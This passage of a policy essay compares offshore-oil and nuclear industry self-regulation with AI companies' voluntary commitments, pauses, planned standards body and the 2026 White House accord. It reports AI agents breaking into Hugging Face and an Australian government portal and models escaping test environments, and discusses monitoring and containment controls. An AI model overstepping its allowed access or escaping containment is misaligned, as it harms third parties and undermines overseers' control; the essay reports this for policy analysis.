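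That September API and another industry group opposed a compulsory system, saying it was hard to see how one would have prevented the accidents in which companies had lost control of a well. A well off Australia had blown out less than four weeks earlier. The National Academies' committee concluded that better management would have prevented most of the accidents the two groups cited. API also took until May 2010, a month after the Macondo blowout, to publish a standard on cementing that the regulator had requested in 2000.

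The commission did not expect oil companies to copy INPO exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between sites and companies keep introducing new equipment. The oil industry was also more fragmented. According to the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors worked in the Gulf. Companies feared that visiting engineers would learn their technical secrets, and wanted assurances that cooperation on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

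Some of these obstacles were less serious than they looked. The commission pointed out that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, and that there were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites. It proposed inspecting the riskiest wells first and extending the inspections over time.

Oil companies also lacked a mutual insurer like the nuclear utilities' NEIL. The commission did not list this among the differences, but it mentioned mutual funds as one proposal for covering spill costs. An insurer would have had little leverage over the largest companies, which could pay for a major accident themselves. The government had more leverage because the oil belonged to the public, so it could refuse to let a company drill unless the company joined the inspectorate.

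### The case for tougher law

The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, thought the commission was still too willing to trust the industry. The center's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* mainly criticises another of the commission's recommendations, that American regulators adopt something like the British "safety case". Under that system, the company running a rig writes a detailed plan for controlling its hazards and shows it to the regulator. The center objected that this left the company to decide how to carry out the plan and kept the plan secret from the public.

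The center had evidence from Britain, where the regulator inspected 100 offshore facilities in 2005 and rated the physical state of more than half as poor. Ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of workers' shelters failed 64 percent of the regulator's tests. The United States had only 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, too few to check whether companies followed their plans. The center wanted Congress to fund the U.S. regulator properly and give it more authority. It also wanted the law to require the best available fail-safe equipment and prosecutors to bring criminal charges against senior managers.

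The center did not discuss an inspectorate like INPO, but its objections to secrecy and company discretion would apply to one. The commission, however, had also asked for stricter rules and a stronger regulator, so the two sides disagreed less than the center's criticism suggests. The death rates weaken the center's case, because Britain was among the European countries with much lower rates than the United States. But those figures compare whole systems of regulation, and they mostly count accidents to individual workers, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

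### The Center for Offshore Safety

Soon after the disaster, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API, the arrangement the commission had advised against. At first only companies that operated in deep water could join. When the centre opened membership to others, smaller companies in shallower water stayed out because of the cost. By 2016 it had just 13 operating companies as members, most of them large international producers.

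That year, the National Academies' committee recommended making the centre independent of API and requiring every company working offshore to join. It suggested, among other measures, that the regulator write membership into new leases or inspect non-members more often. The centre's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that he would love everyone to be a member, but that non-members could already use its tools. Sharing them probably made the industry safer, but it also gave companies less reason to join or stay.

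The centre later cut its fee to a nominal amount, and more small companies joined. By 2022 its members produced about 60 percent of the oil and gas from federal waters, according to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023). The trade magazine *World Oil* (2022) put the members' share of the industry's working hours at about 75 percent. The centre was still part of API and membership optional.

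The centre's audits reach companies outside its membership because the government made audits compulsory. In October 2010 the regulator required every offshore operator to have a safety management system. A 2013 rule required operators to have someone from an accredited outside firm lead audits of the system. The centre accredits the firms, and the regulator wrote several of the centre's documents into its rules. Audits take place every three years, according to API's *Key Improvements to Offshore Safety*. A company can comply fully without joining the centre, which has no power of its own to compel companies.

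These audits are closer to the certification of chemical companies than to INPO's inspections by engineers from other plants. Two National Academies committees, in 2012 and 2016, saw advantages in having a company's own staff do the audits, provided the auditors were independent of the facility, because managers might take their findings more seriously. The regulator chose outside firms, probably because the public would trust them more. The 2016 committee found that the audit information reaching the regulator was too limited to show whether the safety systems worked.

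The centre also lacks INPO's annual confrontation between chief executives. In 2023 the National Academies found that it did not bring top executives together to lead the industry or put pressure on companies that lagged behind. Fear of lawsuits made companies reluctant to share information. Apart from the centre itself, the National Academies saw little visible evidence that the industry was working together on its safety culture. They were less concerned than the commission about the centre being part of API. It belonged to API's technical side, which was organised separately from its lobbying, and using API's offices and staff had left more money for safety work. The National Academies listed the centre's creation among the strong improvements since Macondo.

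Oil companies did more when a safety measure was required for drilling. After Macondo, four of the largest committed $1 billion to a jointly owned company that would keep equipment ready to cap a blown-out well, and another group built a second system. The regulator accepts both systems. Operators need access to such equipment to get a drilling permit, but they don't need to join the Center for Offshore Safety.

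### Too few disasters to measure

Nobody knows whether the centre has made a major blowout less likely. The 2023 review found that official accident figures were low and generally improving, but it could not establish how the risk had changed over the decade. The newer measures, meant to detect problems before an accident, had not existed long enough to show a trend. The audits suggested progress, but some companies were much more committed than others.

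Good safety figures had also been misleading in the years before the Macondo deepwater well blew out in 2010. Between 1992 and 2006, companies lost control of about one in every 499 deepwater wells they drilled, compared with one in 370 in shallower water, and none of the deepwater incidents killed anyone.

Companies had drilled 4,315 deepwater wells in American waters by 2013, with one disaster on that scale. Suppose the true risk was 1 in 4,315 for each well and that nothing had improved since. The chance of drilling another 1,000 wells without such a disaster would be about

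e^(−1,000/4,315) = 0.79

or nearly 80 percent. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked.

Even with better data, the centre's contribution would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The regulator nearly doubled its number of inspectors in the Gulf and issued new rules on well control. Companies also removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms, more for economic reasons than because of safety policy, and this reduced injuries and small spills.

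### Which parts of INPO travelled

| Part of INPO | WANO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Every operator is a member | Yes | No |
| Engineers from other companies inspect members | Yes | No, accredited firms carry out audits |
| Members share lessons from incidents | Yes, though about 30 reactors sent no reports in 2011 | Yes, among members |
| The body is separate from the industry's lobbyists | Yes | No |
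| An insurer requires membership | No common insurer | No |
| One regulator has power over every member | No | Yes, but it does not require membership |

WANO copied INPO's inspections and universal membership, but had no common insurer or regulator to put pressure on a company like TEPCO. The oil companies had a single regulator, but they did not copy INPO's peer inspections, compulsory membership, independence from the industry lobby, or yearly meeting at which chief executives answer for their results. Both groups found it easier to copy INPO's ways of sharing knowledge than its penalties for companies that ignored that knowledge.

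## AI companies move from promises to a planned standards body, 2023 to December 2026

Like the oil companies, AI developers began with shared knowledge and left penalties for later. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The 16 companies promised to:

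- have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave before release
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark sound and images made by AI
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
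- study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House appointed no inspector and set no penalty for breaking the promises. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues firms that deceive consumers, might have acted against a company that lied about keeping them.

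As part of their promise to share information, the companies had agreed to set up or join a forum for common safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. INPO's exchange of incident reports served a similar purpose, but INPO also inspected and graded its members.

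The companies promised more in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen of them, including xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, in a framework to be published by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the model's risk below that level.

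Like the biologists' moratorium, that rule covered whether to do something, not only how to do it. But each company chose its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published a framework.

### Scores for keeping the White House promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave companies credit only for conduct they had publicly disclosed.

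The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

A company that scored zero may have had excellent security for its weights and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they keep their promises in a way that others can verify. OpenAI's high score likewise reflects what the company had published, not how safe its models were.

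Some of the promises, like Responsible Care's pollution code, were also too vague to test well. A company could claim to have studied harms to society after publishing one paper on bias. Unlike King and Lenox's study, the study of the AI promises had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the 52 percent the companies would have done without signing.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

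Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the containment levels that biologists use for dangerous microbes, which Asilomar helped shape. If a model became dangerous enough to need the next level of protection before that protection was ready, Anthropic would pause training until it was. The policy made little allowance for what competitors might do during a pause.

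OpenAI was more guarded, and in April 2025 it wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic moved in the same direction when it completely rewrote its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and on reports about the risks of the company's models.

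In the ten-firm model, a firm that held back alone lost far more than it gained. A developer with a long lead loses much less, because it can stop for a few months and still be first. This may be why Anthropic made a lead the condition for pausing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused some of their work, though neither had promised to.

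### Federal testing without compulsion

The US government meanwhile expanded its own testing, but companies could still decline. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let government scientists evaluate models before the public can use them.

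In early June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in a previous version. It quoted Politico as calling the change the AI industry's latest victory over heavier oversight.

While some in the industry were asking for less regulation, OpenAI published a blueprint that same week for a federal framework to govern the most capable systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was meeting congressional leaders at the time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint provision by provision.

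### Break-ins and the brokers' regulator

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by the end of September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, in some cases into live systems. In June an OpenAI agent had also gained access to an Australian government portal for health statistics, but the public did not learn of it until the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September.

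Also in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected most of its money to come from the industry, because it would need world-class experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. INPO had met a similar need for experts by matching the utilities' salaries. But Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

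FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its members. FINRA inspects firms' records and can fine, suspend or expel them.

FINRA has these powers because federal law backs it. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot resign and carry on as before. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. A broker can also appeal a penalty to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel it.

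In 2024 a US federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and the judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not do that on its own.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly. He pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, the harm that large groups of misaligned agents could do together, and AI's growing role in developing better AI.

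Under Fladgate's plan, outside evaluators would have permanent access to each company to verify its safety measures. The leading developers would coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with one another.

An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that an annual visitor would miss, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments. This was consistent with Anthropic's rewrite in February, which dropped its promise to hold back alone. The company was now asking its competitors to join it.

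Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the essay. Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, which would be a form of peer review. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In the terms of the ten-firm model, he was claiming that a developer would lose so much from an accident that it would take the precaution anyway.

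Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most AI systems, called the warnings about AI irresponsible. CNA reports that Trump phoned while Huang was on stage at a conference, and that Huang thanked him for "seeing through" the warnings.

Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on safety standards without facing a charge of collusion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, which he thought could look like an attempt to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had a similar worry and accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wanted to know who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

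### Each company chooses its own pause

By the time Amodei's essay appeared, two companies had paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

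OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. At the end of the month it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model for similar reasons, although he saw no need for a coordinated slowdown.

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who all stopped the same work at the same time, the AI companies stopped different work on different dates, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

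OpenAI did not put a figure on the cost. But its complaint closely matches the assurance problem that Gunningham described among chemical companies.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The idea grew out of Hassabis's proposal. At a conference in San Francisco that day, Altman said it would be good for the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely".

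Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave more detail, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and their working group was considering several well-known people for chief executive. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds the tasks described in later reports, but notes that her outlet had not verified the original story.

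| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes breaches | Set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors |
| Who belongs | Firms that trade securities for the public, which generally must join by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders, and no law requires others to join |
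| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and can overturn penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not yet set out |

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, which would have made the authority more like FINRA, its model. According to The Information's sources, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead on their own. The planned authority therefore resembles FINRA in name and purpose, but has no equivalent of the agency that approves FINRA's rules or the law that requires brokers to join.

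The authority does not appear to have opened by 4 December 2026. In its September confirmation, OpenAI described work in progress, and none of the three companies is known to have announced a launch. In its statement on people remaining in control, issued after it decided to publish new figures about its models in November, OpenAI still treats shared standards as something the industry has yet to establish.

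Critics began objecting before the plan was complete. Senator Bernie Sanders, who feared that the rules would not bind the largest companies, told an AI safety event in Washington that the world needed "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Bill Gates also said that self-regulation would not be enough. Gomez, by contrast, feared that the largest companies would use the rules against smaller ones.

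### The White House accord

That September the government took a smaller part in the companies' self-regulation than they had asked for. After OpenAI cancelled its release, Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the heads of the AI companies to a meeting at the White House. Days earlier, in a speech to the United Nations, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

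On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* explains.

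The accord has four layers of control, similar to those a large company uses to check its own accounts. The first consists of controls on the models themselves, such as monitoring what they can do and whether they behave as intended. The second is an internal team that oversees the models' safety, the third is an external auditor that does the same, and the fourth is an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is complying with the accord.

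The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting between their representatives and the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). He led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the model that Hassabis had in mind. The dates below come from the White House's statement, as reported by CNA (2026).

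| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

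The last commitment is the weakest, because a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking the commitment. Faisal notes that the accord has no penalty for missing any deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that also described the accord as nonbinding.

The planned Standards Authority would certify outside auditors, but the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, when the authority may not yet exist. They may therefore choose auditors before anyone has agreed what an auditor of frontier AI should know or how independent it should be. Each company would also presumably pay its own auditor, as chemical companies do under Responsible Care.

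The dates in December all concern how a company supervises its models. None of them limits how powerful a model may become.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a level of capability and commit not to go beyond it until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. They would also agree on common ways to test models and check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

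A shared limit needs a shared measure, and Pachocki chose perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Suppose the model gave the tokens that did come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always had to choose between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero, so a lower score means better predictions.

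OpenAI published such scores for its own models for the first time. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main ones. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
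|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do. The range in the last row is only 0.02 wide, so a limit near it would apply equally to all companies only if they measured the score very consistently.

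That would be difficult now, because developers test their models on different texts. OpenAI's figures come from internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Competitors cannot run the same test without that code, and a model that predicts code well may score differently on novels or legal documents. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others. Perplexity does not translate directly into skill at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

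A model can also become more capable without improving its perplexity if it reasons at length before answering, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still sell a much stronger system. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which could capture some of this added capability.

Companies now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki gives a successor to this method as one example of a milestone that might allow developers to pass the first limit. He thinks the matter is urgent because AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these might outpace improvements in monitoring.

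The proposal has the same form as the 1974 letter from Berg's committee, but the letter specified which experiments to put off. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

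Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He linked it to the White House accord, under which the companies had already agreed to develop standards and best practices. He also suggested that discussing perplexity could help. Neither the essay nor the first press reports named another developer that had agreed to the limits.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures of progress, and thanked OpenAI for releasing the figures despite the real disadvantage to itself. Pachocki had also acknowledged this disadvantage, since the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But OpenAI measured the figures itself, and outsiders would need access to its models and test data to confirm them.

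OpenAI has since supported more than a temporary limit, at least in principle. In its statement on human control, it proposes limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers succeed in making it share human aims. The limits could move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also argues that developers need common standards so that the more cautious ones do not fall behind.

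### Verification backed by law

SB 813, a California bill, offers a different way to persuade companies to accept outside checks. In the version that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private verification bodies, and a developer could choose to have one certify its model. If the model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence when the victim sued.

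The bill would therefore reward companies that accept an audit, whereas FINRA punishes companies that break its rules. Companies whose models could do the most damage would benefit most, because they would have the most to fear from lawsuits. However, a careless verification body might attract clients by granting certificates easily, and people harmed by a certified model would then find it harder to win compensation. To guard against this, the bill would let the attorney general withdraw approval from a body that failed to follow its own plan or lost its independence from the AI industry.

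On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its health website, and it described OpenAI's disclosure of the incident as inadequate.

Under the Australian plan, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that did not comply, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a bill or said when the rules would start or which companies they would cover.

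The United States may also reconsider. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee on AI policy. Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI development, so any new federal law would probably have to overcome his objections.

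## What carries over to frontier AI

After six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, President Trump said they were "really going to be policing each other", as Sanger reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). Nuclear utilities have policed each other for decades and biologists did so for seven months, but American chemical makers mostly did not. The three groups worked under different conditions, and AI companies have only some of the ones that helped.

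| Condition | Biologists, 1974 | Nuclear utilities | US chemical makers before 2005 | AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | They feared so | Yes | Yes | Probably, but no accident has been large enough to tell |
| Holding back loses little business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for careful testing and short pauses |
| Everyone who matters takes part | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes | No, though members made most of the output | No |
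| Outsiders can measure the danger | No, but they could spot a breach | Partly | Emissions, from 1987 | Not reliably |
| Members open their work to inspectors | They published it | Yes | Only if they chose to | Some have promised to |
| A breach is expensive | It cost colleagues' goodwill | Yes, through the insurer and the regulator | No | No |
| A government stands behind the rules | Not until 1976 | Yes | Not behind the code itself | It has intervened, but without fixed rules |

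### Hostages of one another

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 essay, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, the same image Rees used for the nuclear utilities. Bhardwaj worries about an AI system that shuts down an electricity grid or causes mass misdiagnosis in hospitals, and he thinks companies should act before they lose credibility. He also warns that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, its competitors may feel they have to follow, a danger the utilities hardly faced.

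These two kinds of dependence work against each other. A company that fears a shared disaster has a reason to restrain its rivals, but if it also fears falling behind them, it has a reason to drop its own precautions.

Nobody has a good figure for what one developer's accident would cost the others. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance firm that employs Trout, estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. Total losses could run to trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses lost interest in AI and investors moved their money out, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). But much of that loss would fall on the wider economy, so the total overstates what rival developers would lose. AIUC also sells insurance, so it may have an interest in a high estimate, although researchers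 from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write its report.

Despite the break-ins of 2026, orders for Anthropic's first public share sale reportedly exceeded the supply six times over, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Regulators have been more wary, and the company's prospectus discloses an investigative demand from the FTC, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic cannot blame all of this on its competitors, because its own models had also escaped from tests.

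Insurers come closest to treating the AI industry as a single group. Bloomberg Law reports that by the middle of 2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states. The exclusions were for commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage that a business causes. If an exclusion applies to all generative AI, a business can lose coverage however careful its AI developer is.

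David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, sits on INPO's independent advisory board. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September that no escape so far was probably bad enough to inspire a serious system of self-regulation. The federal government has for years made insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Executives could then see what a competitor's accident might cost them before one happens, although an estimate is unlikely to motivate them as strongly as Three Mile Island motivated the nuclear industry.

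### The price of stopping

The ten-firm example shows why a company might accept a rule on testing but refuse one that stops its training. An expected penalty of 5 is enough to make a company take a precaution that loses it no business, but if obeying also means losing business worth 40 to rivals (r = 40), the expected penalty has to reach 45. The expected penalty a company actually faces depends on how often the industry catches a breach.

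| Chance of catching a breach | Penalty needed for a rule on careful testing | Penalty needed for a rule to stop training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 450 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 9 in 10 | About 6 | 50 |

A halt is therefore no harder to enforce than a testing rule if it is nine times easier to check. If inspectors could spot a banned training run nine times in ten, but a skimped test only once in ten, the penalty needed to deter either would be 50. But the gain from cheating grows with time. If the figures are for one year, a firm that trained secretly through a three-year halt would gain 135, and a single penalty at the end would have to be three times as large as the table shows.

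Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks AI companies have already given in to commercial pressure. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The same article contains some evidence that customers may instead reward a company for its principles, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But Anthropic had refused only one client and kept selling its product to everyone else, and customers cannot download a model that its developer has decided not to release.

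*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their companies' recent pauses when they called for tighter rules. Those pauses show that restraint can be bearable for a few weeks, but they are little evidence of whether it would be bearable for a year.

The DNA moratorium is the only one of the three older cases in which competitors stopped work altogether, but there was almost no commercial rivalry among them. Biologists competed fiercely to publish first, but nobody was selling anything made with the technique, so Eli Lilly could stop its work too without losing customers to a competitor. The deferred experiments were also a small part of the field. Two years after the halt ended, UCSF and Harvard were racing for the rat insulin gene, a step towards a drug, and the race led to the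 first known breach of the guidelines.

A long halt in AI training would therefore require companies to do something that the biologists, utilities and chemical makers never did. The lack of precedent doesn't make a halt impossible, but its supporters cannot cite Asilomar as proof that competitors with products on the market will stop together without a law.

### Newcomers, open models and foreign firms

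Victor would start with the smallest possible group, the big companies working in the United States, and expand from there. A few firms control most of the frontier market, so a few agreements could cover most of it. He thinks delay is risky because more companies, in China and elsewhere, will learn to build frontier models.

His plan would work better for rules on testing than for a halt. In the ten-firm example, a halt no longer benefits members once outsiders take more than 55 percent of the business that members give up. If a small group held most of the market, outsiders might at first take much less than that. But a halt gives outsiders time to improve their models, so their share would probably grow. Careful testing drives away few customers, so members can keep it up even if other firms don't join. Members would still suffer if an outsider had a serious accident, as utilities would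 if a nuclear start-up outside INPO had one.

Hassabis's proposal has a second stage for this reason. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later they would have to submit a model before offering it in the United States. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. This requirement could bring in a foreign company that wants American customers, just as the NRC's insurance rule keeps utilities in INPO, but it could not reach a company that sells only in its own country.

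Open models are even harder to oversee, because their makers publish the weights and anyone can run and alter a copy. Nobody can recall every copy if a fault appears later, so the most useful check would have to come before release. That would leave the body's inspectors one chance to find the problem. Victor accepts that open models might need different rules from closed ones.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has the opposite worry, that the large companies will bring everyone in on terms that suit themselves. He accuses them of forming a "cartel". AI Central's newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* supports this charge and calls the safety campaign a form of regulatory capture. It argues that the accord's signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Smaller companies and makers of open models would have to build all of this from scratch. The accord says its measures "may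 make sense to codify into laws and regulations", so the signatories could end up having written rules they already meet.

This is a good objection to expensive procedures, but it is weaker against a capability limit like the one Pachocki proposed, which would stop the leaders first and let everyone behind them catch up. The utilities never had to answer a charge like Gomez's, since keeping a small rival out of the nuclear business would have won them few customers.

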